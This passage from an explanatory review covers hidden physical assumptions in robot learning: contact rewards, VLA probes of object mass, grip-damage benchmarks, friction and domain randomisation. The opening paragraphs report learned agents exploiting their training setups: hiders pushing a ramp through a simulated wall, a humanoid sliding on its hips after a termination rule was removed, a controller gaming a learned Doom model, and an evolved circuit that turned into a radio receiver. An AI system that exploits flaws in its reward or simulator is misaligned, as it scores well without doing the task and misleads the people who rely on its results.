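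The hiders also found an exploit, pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it, according to the researchers' blog post quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). This exploit came from the way MuJoCo calculates contact. The experiment shows how training finds errors in a simulator, but it produced no real-world failure because the agents were never meant to control a real robot.

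*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, several of which involve physics. In one, researchers searched for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed it could not move with its feet almost never touching the ground. But they had removed the rule that ended an attempt when the torso dropped too low, and the humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. The simulated physics may not have been wrong, since a real robot might also slide on a slippery floor, depending on the friction at its hips and how much scraping they could take.

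A policy can also pick up wrong assumptions from a learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a network on the video game Doom, then trained a controller using only the network's predictions. The controller learned to move in a way that kept the predicted monsters from shooting fireballs, but this doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller tends to visit situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

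Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but it can still introduce a hidden assumption. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit to produce a steady oscillation. The algorithm found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. The circuit scored almost perfectly in that laboratory, but only with a computer close by.

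The collection includes such exploits in hand-written simulators, learned simulators and real hardware. Because it consists of cases that surprised researchers, we can't use it to estimate how often policies learn them.

### Restricting a policy to contacts that occur in reality

One way to prevent these exploits is to reward only contacts that a real robot has made. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) do this with a single real demonstration. They track points on the objects in a video of the demonstration and represent each object in the simulator as a group of small spheres. They then replay the robot's recorded actions in simulation and adjust the spheres so that the simulated objects move as much like the real ones as possible.

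Replaying the demonstration with the adjusted spheres gives a list of which parts touch and in what order. In the researchers' test task, which was to put a block into a hole in a box, the gripper touches the block, the block touches the box around the hole, and the block touches the inside of the hole. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reproduce each contact in turn. The main term of the reward is

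exp(−max dᵢ / σ)

where dᵢ is the distance between the two parts that should make contact i, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Because the formula uses the largest distance, the policy can't earn a high reward by making some of the contacts and ignoring the rest. A separate penalty discourages collisions that were not part of the demonstration. Finally, the researchers use the simulated policy to generate training data for a VLA, which controls the real robot.

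The tests of the method used a 40 mm block and a 42 mm hole, with 20 starting positions. All versions used the same policy to pick up and align the block and differed only in how they had learned to insert it.

| Version | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Adjusted spheres and contact reward | 16 of 20 |
| Adjusted spheres, hand-designed reward | 10 of 20 |
| Original spheres, hand-designed reward | 6 of 20 |
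| Original spheres, contact reward | 4 of 20 |

The full method clearly did better than both versions with the original spheres. The evidence for the contact reward itself is weaker, because a difference as large as 16 against 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The contact reward also did not help with the original spheres, probably because it then directed the policy to contacts in slightly wrong places.

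Adjusting the spheres reduced the average error in the block's simulated position from 13.1 to 9.1 mm. That is still several times the 2 mm of clearance, so the policy succeeded without an accurate simulation of the block's whole path. The results come from one task with one rigid block. The method's reward discourages unrealistic contacts, but it also discourages realistic ones that the demonstrator did not use.

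### Demonstrations contain true physics but few values

Real demonstrations are a useful reference because the contacts in them happened. For the same reason, a policy trained only on them can't inherit a simulator's errors. But they cover only the objects and surfaces that were in the room.

If every recorded mug weighed about 300 g, the data do not show how to handle a 500 g one. If the mugs' weights varied but the demonstrators always closed the gripper fully, the data show the same action for every weight. Recording more demonstrations of this kind only estimates the same habit more precisely.

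A policy can also fail when demonstrators do adjust their grip, but for a reason that the recording leaves out. In the earlier example of the opaque milk cartons, the empty one buckles at 6 N, and the full one slips at anything less than 9.8 N. Suppose the demonstrators know which is which, and succeed every time by squeezing the empty cartons with 4 N and the full ones with 12 N. The camera images look the same, so a policy that copies the distribution of squeezes will choose the wrong one half the time. A policy trained to minimise the squared error will fail every time, because it learns the average squeeze, 8 N, which crushes the empty carton and drops the full one.

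*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a narrow dataset released with the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The dataset contains 200 seconds of simulated walking on flat ground. The robot trots the whole time and never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one of 10,000 rows. A network trained on this dataset has to predict falls without any examples of them.

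Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still when he tested them in a separate physics model. The narrow data may only partly explain this, because the training portion of the file was also tiny, about 0.13% of the amount of data reported for the original model.

### Pretraining on images and text contains no forces

The images and text used to pretrain a VLA contain no direct record of the forces at a robot's fingers. A photograph of a hand holding a mug looks much the same whether the fingers press with 3 N or 12 N. Text does contain relevant facts, for instance that a litre of milk weighs about a kilogram, and the network may be able to repeat them. But a gripper command is a number whose effect depends on the particular motor and controller, and general text doesn't explain how to choose it.

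If the demonstrators used the same motion for every object, a policy can't learn from the robot data to adjust its lift to an object's weight. This may be why most policies in the milk-carton experiment commanded the same lift for the full carton as for the light one, though that experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the robot data. A pretrained network might represent the difference between full and empty but not use it, because its training never required it to.

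### What more data or a better simulator can repair

A wrong value is the easiest error to repair. Engineers can measure the real friction or mass and put it into the simulator, a process called system identification, or they can collect demonstrations with a wider range of objects. The filled-in drawer handles were also this kind of error, and better collision shapes corrected them. These repairs cover only the objects somebody has measured or recorded, so the problem can return with a new mug.

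A wrong law is harder to correct than a wrong parameter value, because a value that fits one situation will be wrong in another. Suppose the friction at a soft fingertip grows as the two-thirds power of the squeezing force. If each finger can support 2 N when squeezing with 4 N, the measured friction coefficient is 0.5. A simulator using that coefficient predicts that two fingers, each squeezing with 32 N, can hold 3.3 kg. But eight times the squeezing force produces only four times the friction, so the real limit is 1.6 kg. Changing the coefficient to 0.25 corrects the prediction at 32 N but halves the predicted friction at 4 N, which was correct before.

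*PGDG* (2026) trained a two-armed robot in simulation and tested it on real objects. The most common failure was unexpected slipping, which the paper attributes mainly to differences in friction and contact, since real cardboard compresses and its edges round off while the simulated object stayed rigid. Developers sometimes compensate for a wrong physical law by deliberately setting a parameter to the wrong value. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that sets friction above its real value instead of modelling how skin deforms. This may produce the right grip in some cases, but in others it gives the policy extra friction to exploit.

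When a simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest using a residual model, a network that learns from real data to correct the simulator's output. More real data can therefore help even when the simulator uses a wrong physical law, provided the data cover the situations the policy will encounter.

Better predictions don't guarantee a better policy. Singh took a released learned simulator that produced working policies and further trained 18 copies of it on data from the physics model used for testing. All 18 predicted that model's motion more accurately than the original simulator did, one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. This result comes from one simulated robot, but it is a good reason to judge a simulator by the policies it produces as well as by its average error.

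A policy that lacks information about a physical quantity needs a new source for it. More images of opaque cartons won't show which ones are full, and neither will a simulator with perfect contact physics if the policy still receives only images. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a policy first learned finger motions for turning nuts and screwdrivers in a simulation without touch. People then used those motions while steering a real robot, and a new policy learned from the recordings, which included touch. *ReDex* (2026) also starts from hand policies trained in simulation. People physically correct individual fingers on the real hand, and these corrections help train a policy that takes force into account.

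A new sensor is useful only if training teaches the policy to use its readings. If every recorded carton was full, or the demonstrators squeezed every carton equally hard, the force readings in the data would have no connection to the recorded squeeze.

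## Assumptions about mass and grip force

Xu tested separately whether VLAs have information about an object's weight and whether they use it when they move the arm. The policies included π₀, its successor π₀.₅, OpenVLA and the compact SmolVLA.

### What the networks encode about weight

Xu gave seven VLAs single camera frames from two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, along with an instruction to pick up a named object. The frames covered 200 objects from one collection and 88 from the other. The VLAs received no readings from the robot's joints, so any information about weight had to come from the object's name and appearance.

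For each frame, Xu recorded the activations for the object's name, each camera view and the resulting action, and trained probes to predict 12 properties from them. Five are physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The other seven include category, material and price.

The labels came from GPT-4.1, a language model. It compared objects two at a time, for instance to decide which was heavier, and Xu combined its answers into a ranking. The probe for mass also works on pairs. It calculates

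h = w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two objects, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. If h is positive, the probe ranks object i as the heavier one. Xu tested the probes on objects that were absent from their training data, where a guess is right half the time.

The probes for mass, working from the object's name, scored 0.19 above chance on average, so they ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. The probes for category and material scored 0.41 and 0.37, but these scores aren't quite comparable with the one for mass, because a probe for category chooses among several classes, so chance is lower and the probe can score further above it. Price and sound (whether people associate the object with making a noise) are fairer comparisons, since those probes also had to order pairs. They scored 0.30 and 0.31. The probes could therefore recover an object's price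 from the networks' activations more accurately than its mass.

The labels may explain part of that difference. GPT-4.1's mass comparisons agreed with measured weights about 84% of the time, while its sound comparisons agreed with human ratings 96% of the time. There was no human data to check its friction labels against.

A probe can succeed by finding one weak direction among thousands, so Xu also used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether a property shapes the overall arrangement of the activations. For every pair of objects, this method measures the distance between their activations and the difference in the property, and it calculates the rank correlation between these distances and differences. A score near 1 means that objects of similar weight have similar activations, and a score near 0 means that weight is unrelated to the distances.

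In the activations for object names, the highest scores were 0.29 for the place where people usually keep the object and 0.28 for its material. No physical property scored above 0.21. Price scored highest in the camera activations, at 0.28 for the outside camera and 0.31 for the wrist camera. Fragility scored zero or less in both cameras' activations and in the action activations, although probes could read it from all three. An egg and a golf ball could have nearly the same activations except along the one direction that the probe uses.

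Xu ran the same tests on the vision-language models the VLAs were built from. In the activations for object names, the VLAs had lower probe scores than their base models for 11 of the 12 properties. The drops for fragility (0.10), mass (0.08) and deformability (0.07) were among the four largest. In the activations for the outside camera, the score for mass rose by 0.08. Robot training thus seems to reduce the information about mass in the activations for an object's name and increase it in those for its image. It hardly changed which properties dominate the arrangement.

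### Heavier containers in LIBERO

LIBERO gives every object a density of 100 kg per cubic metre, a tenth that of water. MuJoCo multiplies this by the volume of the object's collision shape to get the mass, so a bigger object is always heavier, whatever it is made of. Containers weigh 5 to 68 g, which is about right if they are empty.

The milk carton's collision shape has a volume of about 317 cubic centimetres, which gives it a default mass of 31.7 g. To fill the carton, Xu added the mass of enough milk to occupy 85% of that volume. At 1.03 g per cubic centimetre, the milk adds about 277 g, for a total of 308.9 g. Across the tasks, the full containers weighed between 48 and 648 g, which is 8 to 25 times their default masses.

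In 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction signalled the extra mass. Two further conditions changed the wording but not the mass:

| Condition | Object's name in the instruction | Carton's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "milk" | 31.7 g |
| Rephrased | "carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Empty | "empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Full | "full carton of milk" | 308.9 g |

Another ten tasks used open mugs and bowls. In these, Xu rendered coffee or soup inside the container, added the liquid's mass and did not change the instruction. Six of the policies attempted every task 20 times in each condition.

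All six policies succeeded less often with the full closed containers. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of the drop came from rewording the instruction, which alone lowered success rates nearly as much as rewording it and adding the mass. Compared with the "empty" condition, the added mass lowered no policy's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. These results are better evidence that some VLAs are sensitive to phrasing than that they fail when weight increases tenfold.

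Success also fell when the contents were visible, from 93% to 74% for π₀-FAST (a variant of π₀ that generates its actions as tokens) and from 90% to 77% for π₀.₅. Xu did not test visible contents at the original mass, so either the weight or the unfamiliar image could have caused the drop.

A policy with force to spare may succeed without adjusting its lift, so Xu also compared the commands themselves. The comparison covers the ten commands that start when the gripper closes on the object, and the distance d between two attempts is the root mean square difference between their commands. The ratio R is then

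R = d_OX / (½(d_OO + d_XX))

where d_OX is the average distance between an attempt in the original condition and one in the changed condition, and d_OO and d_XX are the average distances between attempts within the same condition. Suppose repeated lifts of the light carton differ by 2 mm per step, repeated lifts of the full carton also differ by 2 mm, and a light and a full lift differ by 3 mm. R is then 1.5. A value of 1 means that the change of condition moved the commands no further than simply repeating the task does.

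For vertical motion, almost all values lay between 0.97 and 1.07. The exceptions were SmolVLA with the reworded instructions (1.35 to 1.40) and, when the contents were visible, π₀-FAST (1.33) and VLA-JEPA (1.15).

Xu compared these exceptions with human lifting to judge whether they responded to weight. In the human studies that Xu cites, people began to lift a heavier object later and raised it more slowly. SmolVLA commanded a lift that was 9.2 mm per step slower when the instruction called the container full, but it also slowed by 9.3 mm per step when the instruction called the container empty and by 6.9 mm per step when the instruction only rephrased the name. π₀-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted the visibly full containers faster than the originals, by 7.3 and 2.7 mm per step respectively. People do the opposite, and lifting faster adds to the force that the heavier mug already requires, because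 the mug must reach a higher speed in the same time.

The human pattern is a reasonable sign that weight affects a movement, but a robot can succeed without following it. A strong arm that tracks its commands accurately can lift a full mug as fast as an empty one. The test also measures anticipation more than reaction. For the three policies with 50-step chunks, Xu kept only attempts in which all ten commands belonged to the chunk in progress at the grasp. The policy had computed those commands before the arm took the object's weight, so they could not respond to it, though the policy might still have adjusted in a later chunk.

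LIBERO gave the policies little basis for learning to anticipate mass. Volume alone determines an object's mass there, so the word "full" could never have accompanied a heavier object in their LIBERO training.

### Objects a hundred times heavier

A tenfold increase still leaves most of LIBERO's containers lighter than a real bottle of milk. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) multiplied the mass of every object by 100 without changing its appearance, which would put the milk carton at about 3.2 kg. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, which predicts future camera images along with its actions, fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and to 36.8% at 200 times the original masses. Together with Xu's 8-point drop for roughly tenfold increases, these results suggest that LIBERO policies have a wide validity range for mass, probably because the objects start out so light. The comparison is rough,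 since the policies and tasks differ.

The extra weight degrades performance partly by pulling the hand below its commanded path once the gripper holds the object. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this without changing the policy. After each action chunk, their program calculates which commands would normally have produced the robot's actual motion. If a command to rise by 10 mm raised the hand by only 7 mm, the program commands a larger rise in the next chunk.

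This correction raised the average success rate of five policies with the heavier objects from 59.0% to 72.4%. In the tasks that put an object into a basket, the average rose from 49.2% to 83.8%. The policies' planned movements were evidently still suitable in many of these attempts, but the assumption that the loaded arm would follow its commands as it did in training no longer held. Like Xu's, these results come only from simulation.

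### Whether the object survives the grip

LIBERO models objects as rigid, so an attempt to move an egg still counts as a success if the egg arrives in the right place, even when a real gripper would have cracked it. Park and colleagues built ManiPhysicsBench to count such cases. It uses tasks in LIBERO and in SimplerEnv, a simulator for evaluating policies meant for real robots, and calculates damage after each attempt.

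During the attempt, the simulator records where the two fingers touch the object, in which direction they press, and the largest force they sustain. A grasp counts if both fingers hold on for at least 0.2 seconds. Afterwards, a finite element program divides a model of the object into small pieces and calculates the stress in each as two silicone pads press on the recorded contact points. It raises the load until the object meets a damage criterion. The force at that moment, adjusted for how the gripper's push weakens as the pads and object compress, is the damage threshold for that grasp. If the recorded force exceeds the threshold, the attempt cannot be a safe success.

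The criterion for damage depends on the object. An egg counts as damaged when the tensile stress in its shell reaches 19.9 megapascals, the published strength of eggshell. A boiled potato or a strawberry counts as damaged when at least 1% of its volume has a permanent strain of 0.002 or more, and a paper cup counts as damaged when any point in its wall has that much permanent strain.

The table gives the force per finger that lifts each object and the median force that damages it, with the combined results of ten policies on SimplerEnv.

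| Object | Lifting force | Damaging force | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.43 N | 5.1 N | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 0.63 N | 8.2 N | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Paper cup | 0.01 N | 1.8 N | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Cherry tomato | 0.57 N | 11.0 N | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Strawberry | 0.15 N | 6.4 N | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Portion cup | 0.01 N | 1.6 N | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Walnut | 0.10 N | 63.5 N | 56.7% | 56.7% |

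The policies put the egg in the right place in 54 of 120 attempts, but only one of those 54 avoided damage. Across the first six objects in the table, the policies succeeded in 48.3% of attempts and succeeded safely in 13.5%. On LIBERO, the corresponding rates for twelve policies were 12.3% and 1.9%. The LIBERO figures are weaker evidence about grip, because several of those policies never completed any task with these objects.

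A command to close fully does so much harm because the gripper's controller increases the force with the distance between each finger's target and its actual position. In LIBERO, each finger presses with 1 N per millimetre of that distance, up to 20 N. An egg 45 mm wide stops each finger about 22 mm short of the closed position, so the fingers press with roughly 20 N. That is about four times the force that damages the egg and almost fifty times the force needed to lift it.

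The policies could have commanded a gentler grip. Park and colleagues switched off the step in the evaluation software that rounds gripper commands to open or closed, so any value in between would have reached the gripper. For each grasp they analysed, they also calculated which closing commands would lift the object without damage, and they always found some. The policies still closed the gripper almost fully on every object, as one would expect from training labels with only two values.

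### How far to trust the damage thresholds

The eggshell model has the best support. Park and colleagues used it to predict the loads at which half eggshells broke in published compression tests. They did not fit the model to those tests, and its predictions were 8% to 21% too high.

For the benchmark, however, the researchers count an egg as damaged when the first crack starts on the inside of the shell, at about 5 N. The half shells in the published tests broke at about 35 to 50 N, so a squeeze of 20 N may leave an egg with a fine crack instead of crushing it. US egg grading downgrades an egg for a hairline crack, but a cook might not mind. For the soft foods and the containers, the researchers checked the materials' behaviour against published data, but they did not check the force at which the whole object fails.

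They also recalculated the results with all contact forces halved or doubled. Halving the forces raised safe success on SimplerEnv to at most 24.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 3.6%. Since halving every force is much the same as doubling every threshold, a twofold error in the thresholds would change the 13.5% figure but would not eliminate the gap between success and safe success.

Nobody has yet confirmed these predictions by having a robot grip the real objects. The calculation also leaves out damage from drops and collisions, and each policy had only 12 attempts per object.

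### Training on graded gripper commands

If two-valued labels cause the hard grip, graded labels should soften it. Park and colleagues tested this on QwenGR00T, the policy with the highest success rate on SimplerEnv. They used the language model GPT-5.6-Luna to find demonstrations in which the gripper handles an object it could damage. For each such object, they set a target force, halfway between the force needed to lift it and the force that would damage it where they had estimates of both. An object that needs 0.5 N to lift and is damaged at 5 N would get a target of 2.75 N, so its new label would make each finger close 2.75 mm past the point where the object stopped it. They changed the closing labels in 8,836 of 53,192 demonstrations and left the arm's movements as they were.

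On the six fragile objects, safe successes rose from 10 of 72 attempts (13.9%) to 18 (25.0%), while total successes fell from 51 (70.8%) to 28 (38.9%). Seven of the eight additional safe successes came from the boiled potato. The original policy never moved it undamaged, and the retrained one did so in 7 of 12 attempts. The retrained policy delivered the egg only once, damaged, and had no safe successes with the paper and portion cups. The demonstrations mention only cups in general, so the new labels did not distinguish a paper cup from a sturdier one.

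To check whether the retrained policy had simply learned to grip everything more weakly, the researchers gave both versions an ice cube with a friction coefficient of 0.12, which slips out of a weak grip. On a scale where 1 is fully closed, the original policy closed the gripper to 0.96 on average and succeeded in 6 of 12 attempts. The retrained policy closed it to 0.94 and succeeded in 7. The retrained policy therefore grips some objects more gently than others, which the original hardly did. This doesn't necessarily mean that it recognises ice as slippery. Most of the demonstrations kept their original labels, so it may close the gripper almost fully by default and use less force only on objects it associates with a gentler grip.

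Besides having different labels from the retrained version, the original had an additional collection of demonstrations and a different training procedure. These last two differences may account for some of the lost successes.

### Real robots with unfamiliar weights

Tests with real payloads are scarcer, and their results are more mixed. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid robot picked up and carried boxes without information about their mass, using a policy trained in simulation on boxes with varied inertia. With a 7 kg box, which brought its motors close to their limits, the robot succeeded in two of three trials, though it needed several attempts at lifting and recovered from a few drops. It didn't need the mass in advance because it could retry a failed lift, which a robot carrying fragile objects such as eggs can't do.

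*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) removes visual cues altogether by using three printed cubes that look identical. A robot arm throws them into a basket beyond its reach. One cube has uniform mass, another has a metal insert near a corner, and the third is hollow and light. For the hollow cube, the researchers also put low-friction tape on the gripper's fingers. A cube's mass has almost no effect on its flight, but it affects how closely the arm follows the commanded swing, and friction affects whether the cube slips before the fingers open.

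The researchers trained each policy on 300 demonstrations per cube and tested it with 50 throws per cube. ForceVLA, which receives readings from a force sensor in the wrist, succeeded on 58% of throws with the uniform cube, 56% with the cube with the insert and 40% with the light cube, an average of 51.3%. GR00T N1.7, which has no force sensor, succeeded on 16%, 12% and 4%, an average of 10.7%. A third policy, DynamicVLA, missed every time.

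Vo and colleagues attribute ForceVLA's lead to its force readings. That is plausible, but the two networks differ in other ways, and ForceVLA already led by 42 points on the uniform cube. The light cube also changes both weight and friction, so either or both could have lowered the scores.

In a simulated test that better isolates the effect of the missing information, the same researchers gave the policies each object's true mass, centre of mass and friction as additional inputs. Success rose by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and by 24 for ForceVLA, while DynamicVLA did not improve. ForceVLA's force sensor had evidently not provided all the information the policy could use.

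In the full simulated benchmark, with varied scenes and objects, all three policies succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts. About 89% of the failures came before the throw, mostly because the robot did not reach or hold the object. The low scores are therefore better evidence about grasping in unfamiliar scenes than about mass.

### Policies that adjust their grip

A policy that adjusts its grip needs a target force, which weight alone does not determine. *Exp-Force* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to choose a grip force before contact, measured the minimum force for a range of household objects. The gripper squeezed each object with 0.25 N and began to lift it at half a centimetre per second, tightening until the object stopped slipping. Fragile items were mostly light and needed little force. A heavy drill needed a lot, but so did a light, slippery peeler. These results fit the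 mug example, where the required force depends on the ratio of mass to friction coefficient.

Some policies accept the target force as an input. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) draws the current and target fingertip forces onto the images that a VLA receives. On a real robot hand, the grip force rose consistently with the target force. The hand grasped and lifted an egg in 70% of trials and a tube of toothpaste in 80%. A VLA can therefore learn to vary its grip force, although someone still has to choose the target.

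A target chosen in advance is of limited use if the load changes during the task. *TactileReflex* (2026) treats pouring from a soft plastic cup as a particularly demanding test because the moving liquid keeps shifting the weight. In *TacDexGrasp* (2026), a robot hand held a paper cup while someone poured rice into it twice. Touch sensors registered each increase in weight, and the controller tightened the grip enough to hold the cup without deforming it. The same hand held a crisp without breaking it while the arm traced letters in the air. These are demonstrations on single objects and give no failure rate, but they show a real hand adjusting its grip as the load changes, which the fixed 4 N squeeze cannot do.

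*TAC-LOCO* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a learned policy for a four-legged robot with a gripper, so far only in simulation. When an increasing external force made the held object slip, the policy narrowed the gripper until the slipping stopped. When the force suddenly disappeared, it opened the gripper slightly. The policy's reward has terms for moderate force and for preventing slip, so squeezing everything as hard as possible would have lowered its score in training. Most of the VLAs in ManiPhysicsBench had no comparable training incentive to vary their grip.

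## Assumptions about friction, and training on a range of values

Unlike its mass, an object's friction depends on what it touches. A robot's joints also have friction, which its motors must overcome before the joints can move. Engineers often deal with both kinds by training a policy in simulation on many friction values instead of one.

### Friction at contacts and inside joints

The limit μN in Coulomb's law applies to surfaces at rest against each other, so μ is the static coefficient μₛ. Once the surfaces slide, friction opposes the motion with a force of about μ_dN at any speed, where the sliding coefficient μ_d is no larger than μₛ.

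Friction in a joint comes from its bearings, gears and seals, and acts as a torque. One part, viscous friction, grows with the joint's speed. Another, dry friction, is roughly the same at any speed, and it holds a resting joint still until the motor's torque exceeds it.

Robots need contact friction to walk and grip, so a policy trained with too much of it lets feet and objects slip. Joint friction mostly uses up torque, so a policy trained with too little of it may send commands too weak to move the joint.

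### Why small errors matter near the point of slipping

Suppose a robot carries a mug on a tray tilted by 16 degrees. The mug stays in place if its coefficient of static friction is at least tan 16°, or about 0.287. With a coefficient of 0.30, it doesn't move. With a coefficient of 0.28, it starts to slide, and if the sliding coefficient is 0.25, it travels 30 cm in about 1.3 seconds. If a policy assumes a static coefficient of 0.30, an overestimate of 0.02 is therefore enough for the mug to slide off the tray, while an underestimate of 0.6 would make no difference.

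The drop from static to sliding friction also makes recovery harder. This mug begins to slide at a tilt of about 15.6 degrees, but the robot has to bring the tray's tilt below 14 degrees to slow the mug down.

Walking robots depend on the same threshold at every step. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) write in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that even small errors in friction or contact stiffness can change ground forces and gait timing enough to destabilise a policy that otherwise works.

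### How far a released object slides

Friction also matters after the robot has let go. Suppose a robot slides a plate along a counter and releases it at speed v. Sliding friction is the only horizontal force, so

μ_d m g = m a

and the mass cancels. The plate slows down at a = μ_d g and stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μ_d g).

A plate released at 1 metre per second slides about 17 cm if the coefficient of friction is 0.3 and about 25 cm if it is 0.2, whatever the plate's mass. If the plate has to stop within 5 cm of a mark 17 cm away, a policy that always releases it at this speed has a validity range of friction coefficients from about 0.23 to 0.42. On a counter with a coefficient of 0.2, the policy would have to release the plate at 0.82 metres per second for it to stop at the mark.

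Mass drops out only because the example fixes the speed. If the robot instead strikes the plate with a fixed impulse I, the plate starts at a speed of I/m, and the distance becomes I²/(2m²μ_d g). A plate 10% heavier than expected stops 17% short, whereas a friction coefficient 10% higher than expected shortens the slide by only 9%. Whether a policy for this task assumes anything about mass therefore depends on which quantity its action controls.

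### A six-legged robot with high joint friction

Developers who train walking policies in simulation commonly vary the joints' inertia, viscous friction and motor strength, but not their static friction. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun et al., 2025) attributes a real robot's falls to this omission.

The robot, Lenovo's Saturn Lite, has six legs, weighs 32 kg and has waterproof joints. In one of the lower leg joints, the researchers measured about 0.44 newton metres (N·m) of static friction, nine times as much as in the corresponding joint of the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. Removing the sealing rings from the motor reduced the friction by 70%, but the robot needed them to stay waterproof.

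They modelled each joint as

I θ̈ + B θ̇ = τ − b · sign(θ̇)

where θ is the joint's angle, I its inertia, B its viscous friction, τ the motor's torque and b the dry friction. The model treats static and sliding friction as equal, so it leaves out any extra torque that a joint needs to start moving.

The measured friction is only about 1% of the joint's maximum torque, but it could still make a robot fall because it blocks small corrections. The motor's torque is roughly proportional to the difference between the commanded and actual angles. With an illustrative stiffness of 40 N·m per radian, the joint doesn't move until that difference reaches 0.6 degrees. Varying the viscous friction can't reproduce this. At one radian per second, changing the measured viscous coefficient B by 20% changes the friction by 0.014 N·m, about 3% of the missing amount, and at rest it has no effect.

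Hu and colleagues compared three training methods. The first varied the usual parameters without static friction. The second used an actuator network, a neural network trained on recordings from the real joints to predict their torque. The third varied static friction along with the other parameters. The researchers tested the policies in a second simulator, Webots, and then on the robot.

| Training method | Second simulator | Real robot |
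|---|---|---|
| Usual parameters, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward but fell when walking forward |
| Actuator network | Behaved abnormally, then failed | Walked forward unsteadily on flat ground, could not climb stairs |
| Usual parameters and static friction | Jittered and jumped, but managed stairs | Walked steadily and managed stairs |

A team that chose its policy by the Webots results would thus have chosen one that fell over on hardware. Testing in a second simulator such as Webots can reveal that a policy depends on a peculiarity of the first, but not an error that both simulators share. In this case, both probably had too little joint friction.

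A simpler cause of the actuator network's weakness may be the lack of stairs in its training data. The researchers collected that data with the first policy, which could only walk backward on flat ground.

Hu and colleagues describe these results in words, without success counts. They also don't report testing the first policy on a robot without sealing rings, which would have shown more directly that friction caused the falls. In a similar case, *HuMBLE* (2026) describes adding joint friction to the varied parameters because the ankle mechanism of a humanoid robot, Atlas R1, tended to stick.

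### Domain randomisation

The general name for this kind of training is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated attempt, the training program draws new values for the chosen parameters, such as friction and mass, and usually keeps them fixed until the attempt ends. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ρ

where J(π, ξ) is, as before, the policy's expected total reward at the parameter values ξ, and ρ is a distribution that the developer chooses. Ordinary training in simulation is the special case in which ρ contains a single value.

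Researchers first used the idea for images, varying colours and lighting so that a vision system would also work on real camera pictures. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied it to physics and became a standard reference for the method. Earlier work, which the paper cites, had already varied friction and time delays to train a robot to pivot objects in its gripper. In the 2017 paper, a robot arm pushed a puck to a target on a table. The simulation varied 95 parameters, including the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg) and friction coefficient (0.1 to 5).

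On the real arm, a network trained without randomisation failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of network trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12. A network with memory did best, succeeding in 25 of 28 trials. It did about as well after the researchers attached a packet of crisps under the puck, which changed the puck's friction.

Peng and colleagues then fixed one parameter at a time and retrained the network with memory. Its success rate fell from 89% to 48% when they fixed the puck's friction, to 29% when they fixed the time between actions, and to 25% when they left out sensor noise. Friction mattered in this task, but timing and noise apparently mattered more.

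### An assumed distribution instead of an assumed value

A policy trained this way depends on the distribution ρ rather than on a single friction coefficient. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Pro-HOI* (2026), two papers on humanoid robots, both list ranges of 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction and 0.3 to 1.2 for sliding friction. A robot trained on these ranges never practises on surfaces with a coefficient below 0.3, but some real surfaces are more slippery than that. For example, Park and colleagues tested grip with an ice cube that had a coefficient of 0.12.

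The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. Peng and colleagues sampled the puck's friction on a logarithmic scale, so half of the values were below about 0.7. If they had sampled uniformly from the same range, only about 12% of the values would have been that low, and the policy would have trained mostly on surfaces with far more grip than an ordinary table.

Even the sampling code can introduce an assumption. According to *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the standard routine in the simulator Isaac Lab draws static and sliding friction independently. If the sliding value is higher, which is physically impossible, the routine lowers it to the static value. When both ranges run from 0.5 to 1.2, this happens in half of all draws, so in half of the training friction doesn't drop when a wheel starts to slide. The bicycle's developers corrected this by drawing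 the sliding value first and then the static value from the part of the range above it.

Randomisation can only vary quantities that appear in the simulator's equations. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing the simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding a torque at the joints, and that the simulator's equations determine what form this torque can take. Widening the parameter range doesn't help if the real torque has a different form. One of their examples is Stribeck friction, which falls as a joint begins to move.

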